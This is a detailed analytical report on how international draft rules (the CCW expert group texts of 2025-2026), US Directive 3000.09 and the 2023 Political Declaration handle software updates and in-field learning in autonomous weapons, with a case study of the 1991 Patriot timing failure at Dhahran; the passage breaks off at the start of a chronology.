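The word "significantly" weakens some of this. If the munition moves the northern edge of its ten-kilometer search box outward by 200 meters, the box grows by two square kilometers, or 2 percent, which hardly looks significant. But if the added strip contains a village market, the commander may have drawn the box to avoid it. The clause also leaves open what to compare the change with. Small steps can add up, as they can with updates, so the only sensible comparison is with the limits that a person last set.

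There is a practical case for some tolerance, because the munition may drift past the edge of its box in the wind or need another minute in the air to turn back safely. The crew could write that tolerance into the mission file, for example by allowing forty minutes of searching and two more for the return. The munition would then not need to change its own limits, so the adverb could be removed from the clause.

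Whether a change comes from "the system" depends on what counts as part of the system. The draft characterizes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components," so a swarm of munitions can be one system. If one munition sends the others a new search area, the system has changed its own parameters and the clause applies. If planning software at headquarters sends the new area and no person looks at it, a state could argue that the change came from outside the system.

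The draft does not explain "human intervention" either. A crew member who reads and approves a request for twenty more minutes of flight has clearly intervened. It is less clear whether an officer intervenes by watching the extension happen on a screen, or by ticking a box before launch that lets the munition extend its flights whenever necessary. If ticking the box is enough, the clause rules out very little, as with France's wording.

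The clause mentions machine learning but does not ban it. A state could field a munition that learns throughout its flight, as long as the learning does not change the mission parameters. A simple program with no learning would still breach the clause if it doubled the search area after an hour without a target.

### The clause on modifications

Under the second clause, states should ensure that someone reviews any further development or modification that would "have a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on the weapon's anticipated effects.

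This test depends on what a modification does, not on how much code it changes. Lowering the attack threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 alters one number but has a large impact on identification, while a complete rewrite of the battery software may have none. Because the clause mentions anticipated effects, it also covers changes outside the targeting software, such as a larger warhead or a longer flight in which the munition passes more vehicles.

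The paragraph before the modification clause calls for "legal reviews" to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon. The clause itself requires only a review of the change for compliance with IHL and does not specify who must conduct it. A state could therefore assign the review to its test engineers, or leave out human rights law, which a full review under Article 36 covers.

The review clause does not specify who makes the modification, so on a plain reading it includes changes that a weapon makes to itself. But it sets no deadline for the review. If a munition relearns what a tank looks like twenty minutes into a flight, nobody can review the new version before it attacks. The clause on mission parameters would not stop this either, because the mission file stays the same. The two clauses therefore fail to ensure that in-field learning about targets, the kind of self-modification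 most likely to kill the wrong people, is reviewed before an attack.

A separate rule in the December draft partly fills the gap by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. A commander who launches a munition without knowing what it may learn could breach that rule. The rule does not mention learning, but it is probably the draft's strongest protection against in-field learning. The United States later called the rule unclear and redundant, and Israel wanted to delete the word "anticipated." Without that word, a commander could argue that a small warhead and a small search area limit the effects enough, even if nobody can predict which vehicles the munition will hit.

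### The debate of September 2, 2026

By the final session, the chair had issued a new rolling text on June 5, turned it into a draft report on July 7, and suggested further changes in August. In the August version, the modification clause referred to a "substantial impact" instead of a "significant" one. The introductory words were also firmer, since states now "must" conduct reviews, but only as appropriate and in accordance with their existing obligations.

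Delegates went through that version on September 2. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides an automatic transcript of what they said. The transcript is unofficial and contains obvious errors, so the substance of the speeches is more reliable than their exact words.

Russia wanted to delete the modification clause as superfluous, arguing that the ordinary duty of legal review already covers modifications. Taken at face value, this means Russia accepts that, as a party to Additional Protocol I, it must already review them. Chile read the law in much the same way but called the clause non-negotiable. Switzerland also opposed deletion, but its reason was that the general paragraph on reviews does not explicitly mention modifications.

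The United States objected to the idea behind the clause. Its delegate argued that states conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and asked the chair to add the word "new" to the general paragraph. The chair could then delete the modification clause or accept an American replacement. Under the replacement, states should review a modification to an approved weapon if it could make any use of the weapon unlawful or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used."

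The American test depends on legal consequences, while the chair's depends on how the weapon works. Suppose a retrained recognizer mistakes 1.8 percent of tractors for tanks, up from 0.8 percent in the approved version. Under the chair's test, engineers can see from their test results that identification has changed, and can then argue about whether the change is substantial. Under the American test, lawyers first have to judge whether commanders may still lawfully use the munition near farms, which requires most of the work of a review. The American wording would also probably leave out a retrained model that its engineers expect to do the same job slightly better in conditions the reviewers had already approved.

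The American text is stricter in one respect, though, because it applies if a modification "could" have the stated result, whereas the chair's clause applies to modifications that do have an impact. After retraining a recognizer, engineers often do not yet know what else has changed. Under the American text, such a model would go to the reviewers without anyone first having to prove that it behaves differently.

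New Zealand saw the same weakness in the chair's text. Its delegate pointed out that it may take a review to determine whether a modification has a substantial impact, and proposed either dropping the qualifier or covering modifications that "may affect" the relevant functions. "May affect" was the best wording anyone offered that day. Engineers could apply it with the evidence they have, and it would keep the chair's list of functions, which is easier to use than the American legal test. It would also cover almost every retrained recognizer, but a quick check of the test results could be enough for most of them.

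The United Arab Emirates supported the clause but wanted to keep "substantial," so that minor changes would not automatically require a review. Pakistan also supported it, and considered it more important for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapons. Pakistan's support is notable because it has not joined Additional Protocol I and so has no treaty duty under Article 36. Brazil called the review paragraph essential for systems that keep evolving. Brazil and Norway showed interest in the American wording, which Brazil thought might end the long argument over "substantial impact."

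China, Israel and Turkey were more concerned with the verb, and did not want the paragraph on reviews to contain "must." Turkey, another state outside the Protocol, also objected to importing that treaty's language. South Korea suggested falling back on a 2019 guiding principle that all sides had already accepted. But that principle is about new weapons, so using it would have dropped modifications from the text.

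### How "material" replaced "significant"

New Zealand had mentioned "material impact" as a second option, and Ireland and Belgium were open to it. The next morning the chair presented a revised draft and said it now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript for September 3.

The table follows both clauses through the drafts. The paragraph numbers moved as the chair added and removed text.

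| Version | Clause on mission parameters | Clause on modifications |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 | Section III, 7(C): "significantly" | Section IV, 2: "significant impact"; states "should" |
| July 7, 2026 | Among the measures in paragraph 36 | Among the life-cycle rules in paragraphs 38 and 39 |
| August suggestions | Among the measures in paragraph 38 | 39(b): "substantial impact"; states "must," as appropriate |
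| September 3 | Evidently 37(d), with "material" | Paragraph 38, with "material" |
| September 4, before adoption | Evidently 36(d) | Paragraph 37; states "must" |

The last row is based on a statement that Turkey made hours before the adoption, which the United Nations also transcribed. Turkey listed paragraphs that contained "must," including the one on legal reviews but not the one with the measures for human control. The list was incomplete, but it suggests that the clause on mission parameters remained a recommendation to the end.

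The group finished the text in an evening session and adopted it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as the final report. Only that document confirms the exact wording of the two clauses. The debates show that the previous day's draft used "material" as the qualifier.

"Material" is a modest improvement on "significant" and "substantial", which suggest measuring the size of a change. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could affect someone's decision, even if it is small. By that test, moving the edge of the search box by 200 meters is material if the box then includes a market, but not if it only adds empty desert. The word also matches Australia's rule on "materially modified" weapons. But nobody attached a number or an example to it, and a state that wants to avoid reviews can dispute what is material as easily as what is substantial.

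Turkey also stated that, in its view, the clause on mission parameters does not preclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorized beforehand. This reading is harmless for navigation, but in general it leaves the clause open to the same evasion as the French definitions. A commander can set very wide parameters at the start, such as a whole province for three days, and the weapon would then rarely need to change them.

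On the same day the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A software update could therefore bring an existing weapon under the draft rules. If an army had drones whose operators must approve every attack, and installed software that could attack without approval, the rules would apply to the drones from then on, even if the operators kept approving each attack.

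The definition also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general class. The chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified. A munition sent after one known column of tanks may therefore fall outside the definition, and neither clause would then apply to it. The definition still covers a munition that searches for any tank in its box.

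The September 3 revision removed another rule relevant to updates. Earlier drafts prohibited states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. If a faulty update had made a stock of munitions unlawful to use, that rule would have given the army a reason to fix or destroy them instead of leaving them in storage. Russia, Israel and Turkey had asked to delete the rule, while France and South Korea wanted to soften it, partly to protect research on countermeasures. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

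### Can a learning weapon be predictable?

The July draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the December version contains none of these terms. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest defense of them, arguing that people can judge an attack in advance only if they can predict how the weapon will behave and it reliably behaves that way, and that investigators can hold someone accountable afterward only if they can trace and explain what happened.

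In August the chair removed the word "adequately" from this requirement. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, or for any complex system, and asked the chair to restore the word. France made a similar request and added that full explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Norway thought the word was unnecessary, since nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to demand certainty, but was willing to consider restoring it.

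Turkey was right about the literal wording. Even a frozen recognizer fails an absolute standard, because engineers may know that it mistakes 8 tractors in 1,000 for tanks but cannot tell which 8. They can predict the rate, however, and a commander can decide whether it is acceptable. "Adequately predictable" can therefore mean that someone has measured how often the version now on the weapon makes mistakes in conditions like those of the mission. No such measurement exists for a munition that has relearned its targets since its last test. The qualifier would make the standard achievable for frozen models but would do little for weapons that learn in flight.

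Other states had broader complaints. Russia found predictability, traceability and explainability unclear and wanted them defined first. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable," while China wanted to keep only "reliable." The chair responded by adding an explanation of what the concepts mean and require.

### What the ICRC and the campaigners wanted

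The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It urged states to keep the measures for human control at their existing level of detail, along with the rules on testing, predictability and reliability. The paper did not propose a ban on in-field learning.

The ICRC did propose two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that armed groups might acquire or modify them. A ban would reduce the number of situations in which software could fail to recognize surrender, though a munition that attacks tanks would still need to hold fire when a crew surrenders.

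The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained this limit. It is meant to exclude objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

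The second addition would limit which targets a weapon could add by modifying itself, although the ICRC did not present it as a rule about self-modification. A munition that added ordinary trucks to its target list would break the limit, however well it had learned to recognize them, and so would a crew that entered the trucks by hand. The limit would not prevent the attack on the tractor, which the munition misidentifies as a tank.

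Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that also wants a ban on targeting people, wanted the section on reviews to become binding. Its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), asked the chair to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section's opening, because the phrase implied that reviewing a modified weapon went beyond those obligations. By August the opening included the word "must", but tied it to the obligations each state already has. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I can therefore read the sentence as a duty to review material modifications, while the United States can read it as creating no new duty.

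### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The member states were to decide on the next step at a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026.

Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that two proposals were under consideration by October. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol to the CCW is a binding treaty, so either mandate would have settled the form of the rules before drafting began. A UN resolution on the subject won the votes of 163 countries on October 29.

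The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

Reuters (2026) reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the organizers to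 cancel some formal meetings.

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse."

The outcome leaves the two clauses without legal force for at least two more years, during which any state can reopen the wording. Turkey had already said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028.

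Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated that way would not need the consent of the United States, Russia or Israel, but it would not bind them either. Their own rules would still determine which changes to their weapons they test and review.

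## United States Directive 3000.09: testing and approving software changes

The main American rule on changes to autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed forces to retest a weapon they change after its main operational trials. The most far-reaching changes must go back to three of the department's most senior officials for approval.

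### Is the 2023 version still in force?

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

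The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no update appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules, although the department may have finished a new version without releasing it.

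The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could not, for example, send new recognition software to the army's munitions without telling the government. The rule is aimed at outsiders, so it may not cover a weapon that modifies itself. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

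Other recent policy favors speed. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That target applies to general-purpose models rather than the recognizer in a munition, but the strategy also treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software," which includes such procedures, took effect in September. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thinks testing could go faster. It compared the department's testing policies with the repeated rounds of testing at leading companies and made 13 recommendations.

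Some Democrats in Congress suspect that the administration wants to use the rewrite to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum could support either weakening or keeping these safeguards, since it calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

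### Human judgment and senior review

The directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Its best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Commanders could exercise judgment by deciding where to send a munition, what it may attack and for how long.

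A more specific rule requires the weapon, after launch, to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. This rule is stricter than the Geneva clause on mission parameters because it is mandatory and has no exception for changes that are not "material." A munition that doubled its own search area would break the rule unless its commander had intended to allow this.

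The directive uses the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The loitering munition that looks for any tank in its search area is therefore autonomous.

Such a weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approve it before formal development, which usually begins after the preliminary design passes review. The same officials approve it again before it enters operational use, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

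Two of the checks before fielding concern later changes. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment.
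- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that apply only nonlethal, nonkinetic force to equipment, as a radar jammer might.

The radar-guided gun on a warship fits the second description. But the exemptions depend on intended use, so a software change can end a weapon's exemption. If an update let the gun fire at people, or took away the operator's ability to stop it, the gun would need senior approval. Under the directive, commanders in the field also need that approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

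*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, proposes widening the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets, including programs that direct weapons from elsewhere. Suppose a program at headquarters chooses the targets and sends simple drones to attack them. An update to that program could change which vehicles the drones attack without altering any code on the drones. Whether the present directive covers the update depends on whether the program counts as part of a weapon system. CSIS's definition would remove that doubt. More broadly, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

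### What the armed forces must retest

Before a major weapon goes into full production, troops try it in realistic conditions, a stage the Defense Department calls initial operational test and evaluation. After that, the directive requires "any further changes to the system" to undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded." The rule sets no minimum size for a change, so it covers a one-line fix as well as new recognition software. It leaves room for discretion, because changes are to be tested "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

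The testing required after a software change is in substance a regression test, the term the directive's 2012 version used. Testers must use the best methods available to the department, and automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must determine whether the change has damaged a critical safety feature and whether it has created new operating states.

The directive does not define "critical safety feature". A recognizer that blocks attacks when it detects a white flag is surely one. The tank recognizer's ability to reject tractors should be another, since losing it would kill tractor drivers. But an engineer could classify that ability as performance and accept a small decline in it in order to find more tanks. The directive sets no limit on such a decline, so testers have to agree on a limit for each weapon before they see the results.

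An operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that describes the weapon's status. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. A simple munition might have four states, with 1 for a permitted transition and 0 for a forbidden one:

| From / to | Search | Track | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
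| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This munition can attack only after it has tracked a vehicle, which gives the recognizer time to score several images. If an update lets it dive at coordinates that another munition sends, the matrix entry from "search" to "attack" changes from 0 to 1, and the munition can attack without tracking a vehicle first. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

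If engineers instead add a fifth state, in which the munition circles while it waits for instructions, the matrix grows from 16 entries to 25. The new state also needs its own tests, again as the testing director decides. Testers might check how long the munition waits and what it does if no instructions arrive.

Retraining the recognizer changes neither the states nor the matrix. The munition still moves from "track" to "attack" when the score reaches 0.9, but different vehicles now reach that score. Testers who compared only the old and new matrices would miss this change. It is simpler to rely on the rule that any change needs testing, and to compare how both versions score the same images, than to treat the recognizer's learned parameters as part of the operating state. The definition is broad enough to include them, but every retraining would then create a new state.

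Testing can also become necessary when the software stays the same. Each service must arrange monitoring to detect changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. Snowfall could be such a change for a munition that the army has tested only in summer.

The services must also ensure legal reviews of any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive refers to other department rules for how to conduct these reviews, but it sets no threshold itself for which modifications need one. On its face, this requirement is broader than the wording the United States proposed in Geneva, which would have covered only modifications that could affect when a weapon's use is lawful.

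### When a change needs new senior approval

A modified weapon needs both senior approvals again if it differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the countermeasures that the department expects from an enemy. The difference must also put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved."

Changed software is compared with the version that passed senior review, not with the latest update. This keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed, as long as someone keeps measuring how far the software has moved from the approved version. But much depends on how broadly officials worded their approval. An approval for "armored vehicles in temperate climates" leaves room for many more updates than one for "tanks on farmland in summer."

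The service that owns the weapon first judges whether a modification needs senior review. It may consult a working group of officials, but it doesn't have to. A service that claims an exemption must record its reason before development and again before fielding. The directive has no similar requirement for a service that decides a modification falls within an earlier approval, although that decision is easier to get wrong and harder for outsiders to check.

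The directive's flow chart covers only the senior review. The path below adds the tests and the legal review. This path assumes that the officials approved the munition for attacks on tanks over farmland in all seasons.

| Step | Recognizer retrained for snow | Trucks added to the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an exemption apply? | No | No |
| 2. Is the change outside the earlier approval? | No, so go to step 4 | Yes, because the targets differ |
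| 3. Do the senior officials approve development? | Does not apply | If not, stop |
| 4. Do the critical safety features still work? | Repeat the old tests and add snow | Repeat the old tests and add civilian trucks |
| 5. Are there new states or transitions? | No | No, if trucks use the same attack sequence |
| 6. Is the legal review complete? | Required | Required |
| 7. Do the senior officials approve fielding? | Does not apply | If not, stop |
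| 8. Field the weapon and monitor it | Watch for errors in snow | Watch for changes in civilian traffic |

The truck update requires review by senior officials even if the software recognizes trucks more reliably than tanks. This is reasonable because civilians drive trucks but not tanks, and recognizing a truck accurately does not reveal who is using it. The winter recognizer can be fielded without senior review, although retraining may have changed every one of its parameters. If the officials had approved only summer use, the winter recognizer would also have required their review.

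### Machine learning in the directive

The directive never uses the words "machine learning," and it applies to hand-written programs as well as trained models. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that when the department published the directive, an official pointed out that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. The directive requires testers to verify that a weapon's AI is robust and to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," but, as NOTUS writes, it lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

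The directive also requires testers to confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." For the munition, testers might give engineers a set of winter images and measure how long it takes to produce a working recognizer. A weapon that engineers could not update quickly would fail this test even if it was accurate when tested.

Directive 3000.09 does not ban in-field learning. Its rule that changes need testing does not specify who makes them, so on a plain reading it covers changes a weapon makes to itself. A munition that relearns its targets in flight could not meet this requirement before its next attack, because nobody could test the new version in time. The directive also requires confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated." A manufacturer might cite the department's earlier tests of the learning procedure and argue that whatever the munition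 learns is only data, but those tests provide the required confidence only if they show the limits of what the weapon can learn.

More detailed documents have to settle such questions, and the directive divides the work among three offices. The director of operational testing oversees standards for trials in realistic conditions, including trials of later changes. That office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, dates from December 2024. The research and engineering office handles developmental testing, which checks whether a design works, and published a guidebook for AI-enabled systems in February 2025. The chief digital and AI office issues guidance on testing AI and on the department's ethical principles, and offers a responsible AI toolkit with questions for project teams about risk, records and monitoring.

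For the winter update, engineers would test the recognizer on images not used to train it, and troops would then fly the munition over snow. Using the toolkit, the team would also record the training data and plan how to monitor for later errors. The department's staff must follow the manual, but the guidebook is only advice.

The October watchdog report described weak compliance with the Pentagon's AI guidelines. According to NPR, the projects in the report included some for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage, so the weak compliance may extend to software that helps find targets.

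### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States dealt with learning systems more directly in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Under one clause, states should use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that the critical safety features of self-learning or continuously updating military AI have not been degraded. More than 50 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

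The declaration's phrase about safety features is nearly the same as the directive's, but its remedy is weaker. Monitoring may find a fault only after the weapon attacks, while a test can find it beforehand. If the munition gradually learned to score tractors as tanks, a monitor could notice the rising scores after several flights, but by then the munition might have destroyed a tractor. The declaration is also not legally binding. However, it clearly includes self-learning systems, while readers of the directive have to infer that they are covered.

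### Does retesting rule out useful learning?

The argument for letting weapons learn is also an objection to the directive. If every change must be tested on the ground, a munition that adapts to snow during a flight may have to discard what it has learned.

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" testing, not a repeat of every trial, and it favors automated tools. An army could collect images during the day, retrain the recognizer overnight, run thousands of automated tests, and install the new version in the morning if it passed. The requirement for rapid reprogramming shows that weapons are meant to change quickly. Even weapons exempt from senior review, such as adaptive jammers, have to follow the testing rules, so the rules were evidently not expected to stop them from adapting.

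The objection is largely correct about learning about targets during a flight, since the directive leaves little room for it. But engineers can reduce the loss by testing some alternatives in advance. For example, the munition could carry two frozen recognizers, one for summer and one for winter, and switch between them when it detects snow. It would adapt to the weather without learning, and testers could examine both recognizers and the switch before launch. This would not help with something nobody had foreseen, such as a new kind of civilian vehicle. In that case the munition should hold fire or request operator input, as the directive also requires when a weapon cannot attack within its commander's intentions.

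### Can a waiver set the rules aside?

The opposite objection is that the directive offers little protection because it is only policy. Any of the four officials in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need." The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it.

But this waiver covers less than the objection suggests, because it applies only to the senior review, which is in the directive's fourth section and one paragraph of its general policy. The testing rules are in the third section, and the duties to allow human judgment and to conduct legal reviews of modifications are in other parts. With a waiver, the army could field the truck update without the two senior approvals, but it would still have to retest the munition and have lawyers review the change. The remaining duties would be easier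 to neglect, though, because the senior officials would no longer check that this had happened.

Directive 3000.09 is only policy. The deputy secretary approved it, and a successor can replace it, as the president's 90-day order shows. The January strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive the directive's testing rules, because the directive gives its own, narrower waiver power to the deputy secretary.

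Congress could make the rules harder to remove by writing them into law, as the Senate bill introduced in June would do for some of them. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but Congress was still considering safeguards in late October (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

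## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991: a software fix that arrived a day late

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to test software changes, but testing cannot help if a finished fix reaches the troops too late. This happened with the US Army's Patriot air defense system in the 1991 Gulf War. An earlier, incomplete change had probably made the fix necessary.

At 8:32 p.m. on February 25, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a warehouse the Army was using as a barracks in a suburb of Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded about 100. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, two Patriot batteries were in range. One was out of service, and the other, Alpha Battery, was running but did not track the missile.

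Congress asked the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to find out why the Patriot system had failed. Its auditors interviewed the officials who maintained the software, examined the code and repeated the main calculations. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) traced the failure to how Alpha's computer kept time.

### How automated the Patriot was

Hawley (2017), drawing on 35 years of work on the Patriot for the Army, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the standard definition. Hawley writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for direct human participation, and that crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991.

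The mode that Alpha was in on February 25 is less certain. In the first days of the war, computers fired the missiles without any decision by soldiers, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Stray signals from American aircraft, radars and test equipment caused Patriots to launch 22 or 24 missiles at nonexistent targets. Engineers changed the software, and crews put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars. Patriot units also switched to a manual mode that let operators decide when to fire, apparently by late January. The mode made no difference at Dhahran, because without a track neither an operator nor the computer had a target to fire at.

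The Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. The software did not modify itself and stayed the same between those updates, but it still became less accurate the longer it ran.

### The arithmetic

When the radar detects something that may be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be on the next scan and sets a window, called the range gate, around that place. It ignores everything outside the gate. If the object appears inside, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the radar last detected it, so an error in the time moves the gate.

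The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the last restart, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The program multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., repeat forever. The Patriot's 24-bit registers kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest.

The computer scientist Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The converted time therefore fell behind by the running time divided by 2²⁰ (1,048,576). After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the lag was 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

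| Hours since restart | Error in seconds | Shift of the gate, from GAO | Shift at 3,750 mph | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 576 m | 250% |

The figure of a 20 percent shift after 8 hours comes from data that Israeli units recorded. Project officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The error grows in proportion to running time, so the shift reaches 50 percent after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the Scud was far outside the gate.

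GAO's distances correspond to a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second, but its text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which is 1,676 meters per second, so the table above shows both results. GAO also gives the computer's time after 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds. This is probably a misprint, because its own figure for the error gives 359,999.6567. Neither discrepancy changes the 20-hour limit, which depends only on the percentages.

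### An earlier correction that engineers left unfinished

Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone does not explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and the time since the last restart should not matter. Suppose one pulse comes 100 hours after the restart and another comes a second later. The old conversion puts them at 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. Both times are wrong by about a third of a second, but the difference between them is still correct to within a millionth of a second. At GAO's assumed speed, that error would move the gate by about two millimeters.

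After further inquiries, Skeel found that an incomplete earlier improvement to the software had caused the failure. Programmers had written the software about 20 years earlier, for slower targets. When the Army sent the Patriot to the Gulf, engineers added a subroutine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed the subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them.

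The program could now subtract the old, inaccurate time of the earlier pulse from the accurate time of the later one, 360,001 seconds. The result was 1.3433 seconds for an interval that lasted one second, so the computer set the gate about a third of a second too far ahead along the Scud's path.

If Skeel is right, the failure came from mixing the original and new conversions. Either one, used everywhere, would have caused no significant tracking error after 100 hours. Skeel does not name a source for this account, and GAO does not mention the unfinished change. But the account explains how an error that should cancel out could move the gate by hundreds of meters, which GAO leaves unexplained.

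A short regression test could easily have missed the fault, since the gate shifts by only 7 meters in the first hour. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, so a test of a few hours would have seemed realistic. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the steps the Army took after the attack.

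### From the Israeli data to the fix

GAO's chronology covers 15 days in February 1991:

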